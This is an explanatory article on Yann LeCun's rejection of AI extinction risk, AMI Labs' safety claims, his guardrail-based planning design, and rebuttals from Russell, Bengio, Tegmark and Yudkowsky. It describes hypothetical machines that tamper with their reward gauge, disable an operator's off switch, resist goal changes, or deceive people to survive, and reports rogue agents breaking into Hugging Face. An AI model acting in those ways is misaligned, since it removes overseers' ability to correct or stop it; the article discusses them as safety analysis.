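# Yann LeCun's case against AI extinction risk and the safety approach of AMI Labs

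## Yann LeCun, AMI Labs and what the company says about safety

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped to create deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. It involves training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computer science's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is a prominent critic of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Since December 2025 he has been executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, a Paris start-up developing an alternative to the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company promises that its systems will be "controllable and safe".

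LeCun became known for his work at Bell Labs, where from 1988 he developed convolutional neural networks, a type of network for recognising images, and helped to build a system that banks used to read cheques. He joined New York University in 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, where he founded the research laboratory FAIR and stayed until late 2025. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune and reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. She wrote that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

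### The ideas in dispute

An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its ability to shape its future. In the second case, people survive but no longer decide anything that matters.

Many arguments that AI poses an extinction risk begin with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Engineers have to turn an intention into something a computer can measure, and the measure may not match the intention. If they reward a factory controller for a high reading on the output gauge, it can earn the reward by tampering with the gauge instead of making more goods. In a weak system, people notice the problem and fix it. The argument known as instrumental convergence, which LeCun rejects, is that a capable system might be harder to fix because most goals would give it reason to stay running, gain resources and resist changes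 to its goals. For example, the controller cannot raise output once someone has switched it off, so staying on serves its goal even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Much of the current alarm about AI concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and use tools. LeCun regards them as a dead end, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated this view at the RAISE summit in July 2026. Part of his reasoning is a comparison of data volumes in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University. Developers typically train an LLM on about 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, at three bytes each. The total is roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has received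 about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since one second of vision looks much like the next, but the comparison explains why LeCun wants machines to learn mainly from cameras and other sensors, and less from text.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes after an action. On a podcast, LeCun described it briefly as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own ..." (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Others use the term more loosely. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the San Francisco start-up World Labs, applies it to models that learn how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. LeCun's definition excludes video generators,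 simulators and digital twins.

LeCun prefers a type of world model called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every detail. For example, if a camera is filming a street on a windy day, a model that must predict each pixel of the next frame has to predict the position of every leaf. Because it can't, it tends to average the possibilities into a blur, a problem LeCun and two colleagues studied in 2016. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its summary and keep the fact that a car is turning left.

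In his slides, LeCun illustrates planning with a world model by imagining that he is in his office at New York University and wants to get to Paris. The planner tries to reduce his distance to Paris. At the top level, the model predicts the results of large steps, such as getting to an airport and boarding a flight, and the planner compares options such as Newark or JFK and different airlines. The best plan begins with reaching the airport, so one level down the planner tries to reduce the distance to the airport and considers steps such as going down to the street and taking a taxi or a train. Lower levels handle smaller choices, such as whether to hail the taxi or call one. This hierarchy avoids having to plan the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements, which nobody could do. Beside the distances, LeCun draws boxes marked "guardrail", which stand for safety limits on the plan. These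 should rule out, for example, running red lights to reach the terminal in time.

### The company

AMI Labs continues a research programme that LeCun ran at Meta. In the post announcing his departure, quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that he had pursued it for several years with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere. He founded the company in Paris on 15 December 2025. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* explains that its name sounds like the French word for friend.

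Alexandre LeBrun, a serial entrepreneur, is chief executive. Most of the other senior figures are researchers. Saining Xie is chief science officer, Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer, and Michael Rabbat is vice-president for world models. Laurent Solly runs operations.

On 10 March 2026 the company announced a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, of $1.03 billion. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to the launch release, Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). Cathay's venture arm led the round with Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Singapore's Temasek also invested. No European start-up had raised a larger seed round. At the time AMI Labs had offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.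 It had twelve employees, according to the New York Times, as cited in heise's *World model instead of LLM*.

The first partner is Nabla, a health-technology company whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. An exclusive agreement of December 2025 gives Nabla first access to AMI Labs' world models, which it hopes to use to build systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify (Nabla, 2025). LeBrun co-founded Nabla and was its chief executive before taking the same post at AMI Labs. He remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, and LeCun was a founding investor, so Nabla's praise for the technology is not independent. LeBrun told Axios (2026) that the partners want to move from assisting with medical note-taking to fully automating it.

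Beyond healthcare, AMI Labs lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices and robotics as its markets. In his Brown lecture, LeCun gave a longer list that included aerospace, finance and defence, and said the company aims in the long run to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". He used industrial examples in the lecture, a modern turbofan engine with more than 1,000 sensors and an Airbus A380 with 25,000. A world model trained on the sensor readings could predict how such a machine will respond to an intervention.

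None of this is on sale yet, and press reports in spring 2026 put a marketable product about five years away. In September Rabbat told a conference that AMI Labs was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. Begeek's *World models* (2026) added that even suppliers and partners of world-model start-ups sometimes do not know exactly what the start-ups are planning. LeCun has described prototypes with "some level of common sense" that flag the event as impossible when researchers play a video in which a thrown ball turns into a cube.

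The most recent news is a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* that, in the study, a small model with well-chosen training data represented the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. The finding concerns how efficiently machines learn, not whether anyone can control them.

### The published statements on safety

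As of June 2026, AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and "are controllable and safe". It also says that world models let agents predict the consequences of their actions and plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails", and it describes its markets as places where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". The site has nothing more about safety.

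AMI Labs adds little in the launch release carried by Cathay Capital. The company repeats the four properties and promises systems that plan under real-world constraints "with an emphasis on safety and reliability".

The wording came from LeCun and is older than the company. He used it in talks in 2024 and 2025. Both "controllable and safe" and "subject to safety guardrails" appear again in the Brown slides, which present AMI Labs' plans and in which LeCun credits the underlying architecture to his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He did not always include safety when he summed up the programme. The sentence Fortune quoted from his departure post mentions understanding, memory, reasoning and planning, but not safety.

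On its website and in the release, AMI Labs does not describe a safety framework, name a safety team, say how it will test systems before releasing them, refer to any commitment it has signed, or mention extinction. The release introduces Fung as a pioneer of "human-centered AI" but includes no statement on safety from her or any other founder. These gaps are not surprising for a laboratory that had twelve employees in March and has no product, but they mean that "controllable and safe" is so far a design goal without a published test that could show whether the company has met it.

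The more detailed safety language comes from Nabla. Groll, Raison and LeBrun (2026) wrote in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* that AMI Labs treats "safety, reliability, and controllability as core design principles". LeBrun signed the text as Nabla's co-founder and chief executive, although he was by then running AMI Labs. The whole text is about clinical software. They look forward to "deterministic, auditable decision-making", in which the same input always produces the same decision and an inspector can trace how the system reached it. They also want clinicians to keep strong oversight.

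After the funding round, LeCun said that the company's kind of AI would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than LLMs, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. He told Newsweek, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, that "controllable" means people can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This is a much stronger claim than anything on the company's website, and it makes safety depend heavily on whoever writes the goals.

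LeCun's remarks about extinction are also his personal views. The headline of Forlini's article applies "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the text the phrase refers to a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed the incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed containment. AMI Labs has not adopted his views on extinction or these incidents on its website or in its launch release.

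### Reliability and survival

"Safe" has two meanings in this debate, and a system can be safe in one sense but not the other. In a hospital or a chemical plant, a safe system is reliable. It keeps the reactor below its temperature limit or puts each patient's results in the right file, and when it fails, someone can find out why. Engineers have long experience with this kind of safety. They count errors, audit decisions and submit the product to a regulator, who certifies it for a stated use.

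Extinction risk concerns a machine that may be more capable than the people supervising it, in situations nobody listed beforehand. To be safe, the machine must still do what people want when its objective conflicts with their wishes, and they must still be able to correct it or turn it off. Certification for clinical use would provide little evidence of either. An assistant that drafts notes and orders blood tests has no means or opportunity to resist its operators, so even a perfect safety record in a hospital is weak evidence about how a far more powerful successor would behave.

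AMI Labs' texts address reliability. They name only industrial, medical and commercial settings, and the partner's more specific promises concern auditing and regulatory approval. Only the word "controllable" could also apply to extinction risk, and the company doesn't define it. Guardrails could in principle help with both, since a limit on predicted outcomes might rule out an overheated reactor as well as an attempt to disable the off switch. But a limit that protects the off switch is much harder to specify, and it would have to constrain a far more capable planner.

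The larger problem of controlling machines that surpass humans is relevant to the company's ambitions. In the Brown lecture, a few slides before he set out AMI Labs' plans, LeCun said "there is no question that machines will eventually surpass humans". He believes guardrails can keep such machines under control too, but he has argued this for himself rather than on behalf of AMI Labs.

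## Why LeCun dismisses extinction risk and how his design is meant to stay under control

LeCun gave all his main reasons for not worrying about extinction before AMI Labs existed. He did so in June 2023, in an interview with Rudyard Griffiths of the Canadian news site The Hub. The interview took place on the day of the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat.

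### Five reasons not to worry

LeCun thinks intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, whereas fears of an AI takeover often assume that a very intelligent machine would want to be in charge. Humans, baboons and chimpanzees have drives to dominate and submit because they evolved in hierarchical groups, but orangutans, he told Griffiths, have no desire to dominate anybody. Even among humans, the cleverest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. If the drive to dominate is separate from intelligence, engineers can leave it out and build in a drive to submit. AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", he wrote in a post that Futurism quoted. He expects people to manage such assistants the way politicians and professors manage staff who are smarter than they are. He repeated this comparison in India in February 2026, in Digital Watch's *Fireside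 Conversation* (2026).

LeCun's orangutan example addresses only the worry that AI will want to dominate people. The factory controller has no such wish, but it still resists being switched off, which is a problem for its operators. To guard against that kind of machine, LeCun relies on his planned design and its built-in limits.

At the debate, LeCun mainly wanted to argue that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". In 1930 nobody could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Engineers then spent decades making jet engines reliable, and people now fly without thinking about them. LeCun compares AI today to jet engines in 1930. He argues that nobody has invented the architecture that will reach human-level intelligence, so nobody can explain in detail how to make it safe, and he thinks it is far too early to call the problem unsolvable.

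He also expects progress to be gradual. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the record of a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he said that machines will reach the level of a rat or a cat before they reach ours. Engineers can run the early systems in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and switch them off if they misbehave. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he gave another reason to expect slow progress. AI systems can improve themselves in coding and mathematics because a computer can check a program or a proof, but LeCun thinks this hardly works anywhere else. That exception is large, because much of the work of building better AI is writing software.

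Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, so the comparison with jets works only if people survive AI's failures. LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI "may hurt some people" but says they will not wipe out humanity (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*). This is reasonable if progress is gradual, because each failure would come from a system only slightly more capable than one people already know how to handle. The comparison offers little reassurance if capability jumps or a fault stays hidden until the system is powerful. Thompson's objection was that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small.

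LeCun also rejects the idea that superhuman AI will simply emerge. He says people have to build it deliberately, and if they can't make it safe, he told Griffiths, "we're just not going to build it". His precedents are from the 1950s, when engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and the US government funded Project Orion, a plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. People dropped both promising ideas because they were too dangerous. He adds that nobody wants to buy a dangerous machine, so companies have no incentive to make one. But the danger of nuclear cars was obvious in advance, and no industry depended on selling them. An AI company would have to recognise the danger before it finished the system, then give up a product that its rivals might still sell.

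Criminals and terrorists could misuse even obedient machines. LeCun calls this a legitimate concern as old as technology, but he expects defenders to win because well-meaning people outnumber attackers and have more money, and so will have more powerful AI. His example is social media, where companies use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Defenders have an easier task there because the company controls what stays online and a post it misses usually does limited damage. With a biological weapon, one successful attack could be catastrophic even if defenders had stopped every earlier attempt. LeCun told the UN audience that dangers of this kind are "very widely overstated".

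LeCun partly agrees with people who fear today's technology, and told Griffiths that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe". He told Thompson that an LLM gets its objective from the user's prompt, which is a weak way to set one because the result depends entirely on how developers trained the model. They can train it on common questions, but the uncommon ones are endless, and on those a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense, as he says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). An LLM with human-level intelligence would therefore be dangerous, but LeCun doesn't believe anyone will get there by making LLMs larger. He thinks LLMs will never be powerful enough to threaten humanity, and that powerful AI will have a different design.

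In June 2023, LeCun bet that autoregressive LLMs, which write one token at a time based on the ones before it, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems. As of December 2026, with eighteen months left, LLMs still underlie the leading AI systems. However, some of these systems now search among many candidate answers, and he describes those as "no longer pure LLMs".

### What he said in October 2026

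LeCun has not softened his view as AI has improved. In the interview that Forlini published on 1 October 2026, he expressed no worry himself and attacked people who do worry, though his attacks don't address whether the danger is real. He called the warnings of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, "incredibly destructive" because they terrify the public. He accused followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement influential in AI safety, of "paranoia", and described Amodei as "deluded".

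LeCun returned to these arguments at an event in Seoul on 12 October. Park (박, 2026) reported his remarks for the Korean news site iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current systems are not intelligent enough to control humanity. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. He ruled out the possibility that a superhuman system would suddenly appear and take over, arguing that AI advances gradually in many fields.

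He also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, which seems to conflict with his remark that they are "intrinsically unsafe". The remarks are consistent if he thinks fine-tuning is good enough for today's LLMs, which he considers too weak to do great harm, but would not be good enough for an LLM as intelligent as a person.

### How the planner would choose an action

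LeCun told Griffiths in 2023 that he had a potential solution to the safety problem, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". In this design, which he calls objective-driven AI, the system chooses its actions by searching for ones it predicts will meet a given objective within safety limits. He described the full architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) and gave a simpler version in the 2026 Brown slides.

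Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a warehouse. A perception module turns the camera image x into a latent state, an abstract summary of the situation:

s(0) = Enc(x)

The world model takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

The robot can feed each predicted state back into the model to predict the states, s(1) to s(T), that would follow from a sequence of actions it has not yet taken.

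Next it scores what it has imagined. The task objective is a cost function that says how far the final state is from the task being done, such as the distance between the box and its shelf. A guardrail objective penalises or forbids predicted states that the designers judge unsafe. In the slides, LeCun attaches the task cost to the final state and guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way, so a plan that delivers the box after knocking someone over scores badly even though it ends well. If the designers combine these costs with a weight, as LeCun combines costs in the 2022 paper, the robot looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest value of

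task(s(T)) + w × [guardrail(s(1)) + guardrail(s(2)) + … + guardrail(s(T))]

where w says how much safety counts relative to the task.

To find that sequence, the robot starts with a rough plan, calculates how a small change to each action would affect the total, and adjusts the actions to lower it. It repeats this process to improve the plan. This works when the total changes smoothly as the actions change. When the robot has to choose between a few distinct options, it can search through a tree of them instead, as a chess program does. Either way, the robot carries out only the first action or first few, then looks at the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this method model-predictive control and have used versions of it for decades. LeCun's main change is to have the machine learn the world model, and part of the cost, from experience.

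Planning is slow, so the 2022 design lets the system train another network, the policy, to imitate the plans it has found, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking. When the policy acts on its own, it chooses an action from the current state without using the world model or the costs. Any caution in its actions comes from having imitated cautious plans, and nothing checks an action before the robot takes it. LeCun told Thompson that his system "can do nothing else" but pursue its objective within the guardrails, but that describes only the planner, not the policy acting on its own.

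### The intrinsic cost and the critic

In the 2022 paper, the costs come from two modules. One, the intrinsic cost, scores how bad a state is for the agent. LeCun compares it to pain and hunger. It might give a high score when a robot is overheating, short of power or holding a dangerous tool, and a low one when the people nearby are happy. He writes that this module must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift.

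The trainable critic is a learned module that estimates future intrinsic cost. Imagine that the robot is about to leave its charger with the battery nearly empty. Nothing is wrong yet, and the trouble may lie further ahead than the world model can conveniently simulate. The robot's memory holds past states together with the intrinsic cost at each moment. To train the critic, the system takes a past state s(t), looks up the intrinsic cost a time d later, and reduces the squared error

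[IC(s(t+d)) − TC(s(t))]²

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate. After enough examples, the critic gives a bad score to leaving the charger before the battery runs out. Dawid and LeCun, in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

Each module contains several terms, such as one for heat and one for battery level, and the agent's total cost is a weighted sum of these terms. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. Learning cannot change what an "immutable" term measures, but the configurator can change how much it counts. LeCun recognized this problem and suggested allowing only simple adjustments to the weights of the intrinsic cost, because complex ones might make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement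 safety guardrails". He also called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

### The guardrails he has named

LeCun gave his best-known examples of guardrails in August 2025, after Hinton proposed that AI should have something like maternal instincts. He replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, and named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He would add many simpler rules, such as "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun regards all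 of these as the machine equivalent of instincts, like those that lead many animals to protect their young and sometimes the helpless young of other species.

Some of these would be much easier to build than others. For the kitchen knife, an engineer can start with quantities that sensors measure, such as the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person. There is no obvious way to measure submission or empathy. As a first step towards empathy, LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a cost that falls when the robot perceives joy in people nearby and rises when it perceives their pain, but the robot would need a reliable way to recognise both. He admitted to Thompson that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", but insisted that it is feasible.

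### Costs and constraints

The designers have to decide how strictly to enforce the guardrails, whatever the guardrails measure. In a hypothetical case, the warehouse robot is choosing between plan A, which goes straight down an aisle where people are working, and plan B, which goes around them.

| | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total with weight 0.2 | Total with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
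| Plan B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With a weight of 0.2, the robot walks through the people because plan A has the lower total. With a weight of 1, it takes the detour. The choice flips at 0.4, where both plans total 4. If the designers instead use a hard constraint that forbids any plan with a guardrail cost above zero, they exclude plan A whatever the weight.

LeCun describes guardrails as both costs and constraints, sometimes on the same page. One of the Brown slides has boxes labelled "Guardrail Costs" under a line saying that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as one source of the agent's discomfort, which turns a constraint into a cost. In his talks he usually uses the stricter language of constraints, in which actions are "subject to" guardrails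 that the system must obey.

The difference matters because an important enough task can outweigh a safety cost. If a longer detour raised plan B's task cost from 4 to 8, the robot would go back to plan A even with a weight of 1, since 7 is less than 8. Under a hard constraint, it would take the detour however long it was. So the claim that a system is safe "by construction" is much stronger if the guardrails are constraints. But sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint, and the designers have to decide what the robot does then. Predictions are also uncertain, so a ban on any chance of harm could stop the robot from moving at all, and someone would have to choose an acceptable probability. A hard constraint also suits LeCun's preferred search method less well than a smooth cost, because the search relies on the total changing gradually as it adjusts a plan.

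### From his arguments to AMI Labs' choices

AMI Labs' most basic choice, to build something other than an LLM, follows from LeCun's view that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. He made this connection himself in the UN speech, saying his new company rests on the hypothesis that there will be another revolution in AI, in systems that can deal with the real world. The reason he gave there was capability. In the Brown slides, he also lists safety among the properties that go beyond what LLMs can offer.

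In the slides, LeCun contrasts LLM-based agents, which go directly from a state to an action, with systems that use a world model to plan. He says AMI Labs' systems work the second way, and he includes safety guardrails in the long-term vision. He proposed giving AI a hard-wired drive to submit in personal posts he wrote while working at Meta, and it is only an inference that AMI Labs will build this drive into its systems.

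The slides also point to papers and public code by members of the AMI Labs team. In the conversation with Manyika, a senior Google executive, LeCun gave three reasons for publishing openly: science advances when others can test an idea, good researchers avoid employers who forbid them to discuss their work, and outside review stops a team from fooling itself. He told Thompson that open-source software is safer because more people inspect it. Openness might also support his claim that well-meaning people will have the stronger AI, since publishing makes the methods widely available, but that link is inferred, and people with bad intentions can read the same papers. He acknowledged to Manyika that a laboratory could publish less for safety reasons, but said the secrecy would slow its work.

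LeCun promises that people will not build a system they can't make safe. To act on that promise, AMI Labs would have to decide what evidence would make it stop, and it has not published such a criterion.

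## The opposing case: Bengio, Hinton, Yudkowsky and the Munk Debate

LeCun's main opponents argue that a machine can become dangerous even if intelligence brings no wish to dominate. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, put this to LeCun on Facebook at the end of September 2019, according to Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. LeCun had shared an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Bengio tried to mediate. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the thread.

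### The coffee robot

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a probability p of reaching the switch. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, its reward is 1. However small p is, the robot presses the button, because nothing in its reward counts against doing so. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, ambition or built-in wish to survive to do this.

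LeCun replied that this would matter only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards", which he compared to building a car without brakes. A safeguard can work in the toy example. If the designers subtract a penalty c for pressing the button, the robot presses it only when c is smaller than p, so a penalty of 0.5 is more than enough when the chance of a switch-off is 1%. LeCun also said that such by-products of a goal are much weaker than built-in drives. The example partly supports him, since the button is worth only 0.01 to the robot at that risk. But when an operator is certain to reach for the switch, the button is worth as much as the coffee, so a penalty of 0.5 is too small when the operator needs the robot to comply.

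A penalty on the button also covers only the button. Zador thought a robot was unlikely to choose killing people as a solution, and pointed out that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he was trying to prevent that too. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and therefore avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value they are unsure of.

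LeCun did not expect designers to foresee everything either. He wanted them to add terms to the objective as problems appeared, much as societies pass laws, and thought this would be easier with machines because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell used the same example against him, arguing that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and was lucky that it could still change it. When LeCun said that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such", Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change.

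By the end, LeCun had narrowed the dispute to the risk that someone would accidentally build a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". The coffee example suggests how an objective could become un-modifiable. A robot whose only objective is to get coffee has the same reason to stop people from rewriting that objective as to stop them from switching it off, because either would mean less coffee.

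LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of errands but not of a job without an end, such as running a power grid. He said that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue one would always win, given similar computing power, but someone would have to specify that machine's objective correctly too. Bengio made a related point when LeCun suggested that AI systems could set objectives for other AI systems, as the judge does in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one network produces images and the judge, a second network, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that if the judge stops learning, the first network settles on a single kind of output that the judge classifies as real.

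Bengio took a middle position in 2019. He thought researchers might well solve the problem, and suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success whereas Russell was not. LeCun thought the discussion premature. He said essentially no AI system was autonomous yet, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels".

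### The Munk Debate

By June 2023 Bengio had changed his mind. He told Griffiths that the recent advances had come just from more computing power and data, and that the missing ingredients might be only a few years away. On 22 June he debated LeCun at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Bengio's partner was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, and LeCun's was Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. The resolution, as given in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, was "AI research and development poses an existential threat."

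In his interview before the debate, Bengio mainly argued that once many people can easily use machines smarter than humans, someone will almost certainly give them catastrophic instructions, through malice or misunderstanding. He also cited instrumental convergence, and added that a machine trying to survive may try to control, please or fool the people around it.

Tegmark described three routes to disaster. A machine might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, as people wiped out species by clearing forests for money. Someone who wants to kill people might use an obedient machine to do it. Or people might lose out to machines in competition, as companies with human chief executives lose to those without them, and the same happens to armies with human generals and then to governments. The hard-wired obedience LeCun proposes does little to prevent the third, because owners afraid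 of falling behind could still hand over one decision after another to machines that obey them perfectly.

LeCun argued that safety is an engineering problem that people will solve. Mitchell said that current systems are tools without desires or agency. She had looked into a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to get past a website's test for robots, and found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in. She accepted that AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and disrupt economies, but thought that society's many layers of institutions would absorb such shocks. She also worried that talk of extinction could itself do harm, and noted that it was "great marketing" for the companies.

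The two sceptics disagreed about how near human-level AI is. In a table of the debaters' positions, von Wendt (2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*) recorded LeCun as saying that superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future, although important elements are missing, and Mitchell as saying that it isn't. Mitchell's reassurance therefore depends on powerful AI being far away, while LeCun, who was working to build it, has to rely on making it safe. Three years of rapid progress have weakened Mitchell's argument much more than LeCun's.

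LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10%, at least ten million times higher. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio estimated existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, saying that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and that he had got it from a show of hands at a research workshop.

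Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. The final count was 64% to 36%, so LeCun and Mitchell won because they gained support. The result is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and they did not say how many people replied. The video of the debate shows a different result, 61% to 39%. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change, and many more people could have switched in opposite directions. Nearly two-thirds still thought AI was an existential threat.

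Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, noticed that the debaters were partly talking past each other. LeCun denied that there was an existential risk because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared the disagreement to two views of fires that spread through a modern city. An outside observer can say they are not a big problem because they are rare, but they are rare because the head of the fire department thinks about them all the time. Byrnes also pointed out that the resolution set no date. He argued that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

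On this reading, LeCun's "no" means he predicts that people will do the safety work and that it will succeed. Someone could agree with that prediction and still support everything Bengio asked for in Toronto, including more research and regulation.

### Yudkowsky and the first attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic than Bengio. He argued with LeCun on Twitter in April 2023. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) and thought LeCun's arguments were nonsense.

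LeCun's main example was the corporation, which he regards as a superhuman entity that societies already control through law. Yudkowsky replied that adding people does not add much intelligence. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension", and noted that Garry Kasparov had won a chess game against a huge group of players led by four grandmasters. One reader objected that chess allows only one move at a time, while in most economic work, as in an army, more people can do more things at once. That helps explain why companies are powerful, but a company is still made of people, who understand its plans and can leak them or refuse to carry them out. Mowshowitz added that law did not restrain the early corporations very well, since the East India Company raised armies and took over a large part of the world.

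Yudkowsky restated his case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, the institute's president. They argue that developers grow an AI system rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on its tasks, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. A system with the wrong goal might behave well until it had new options. If it was also much more capable than people, it would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering.

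Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance because developers can test a safety method only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. At some point developers have to rely on the method for a system that is strong enough, and if it fails then, nobody is left who can fix it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

LeCun answers that he expects gradual progress, which would let people correct each machine before they build a slightly stronger one. He called a "hard takeoff", in which AI surpasses humans almost at once, "utterly impossible". In a related exchange, he wrote that if nobody finds a way to make the machines safe, "we won't deploy them". One reader of Mowshowitz's post concluded that the real disagreement is about how much warning people will get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop.

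Small steps do make LeCun's method of correction more plausible, but there would still be a first system that people couldn't stop, and it might not behave like the one before it. A version of Russell's robot that is too clumsy to work the button never presses it, so even a long record of good behaviour doesn't show what a more dexterous version with the same reward would do. LeCun would reply that his robot has a guardrail against pressing the button and that the guardrail applies at every level of ability. Yudkowsky's argument fails for that machine if the guardrail covers every way of disabling the operator, but if it misses one, gradual progress may only delay the discovery of that gap.

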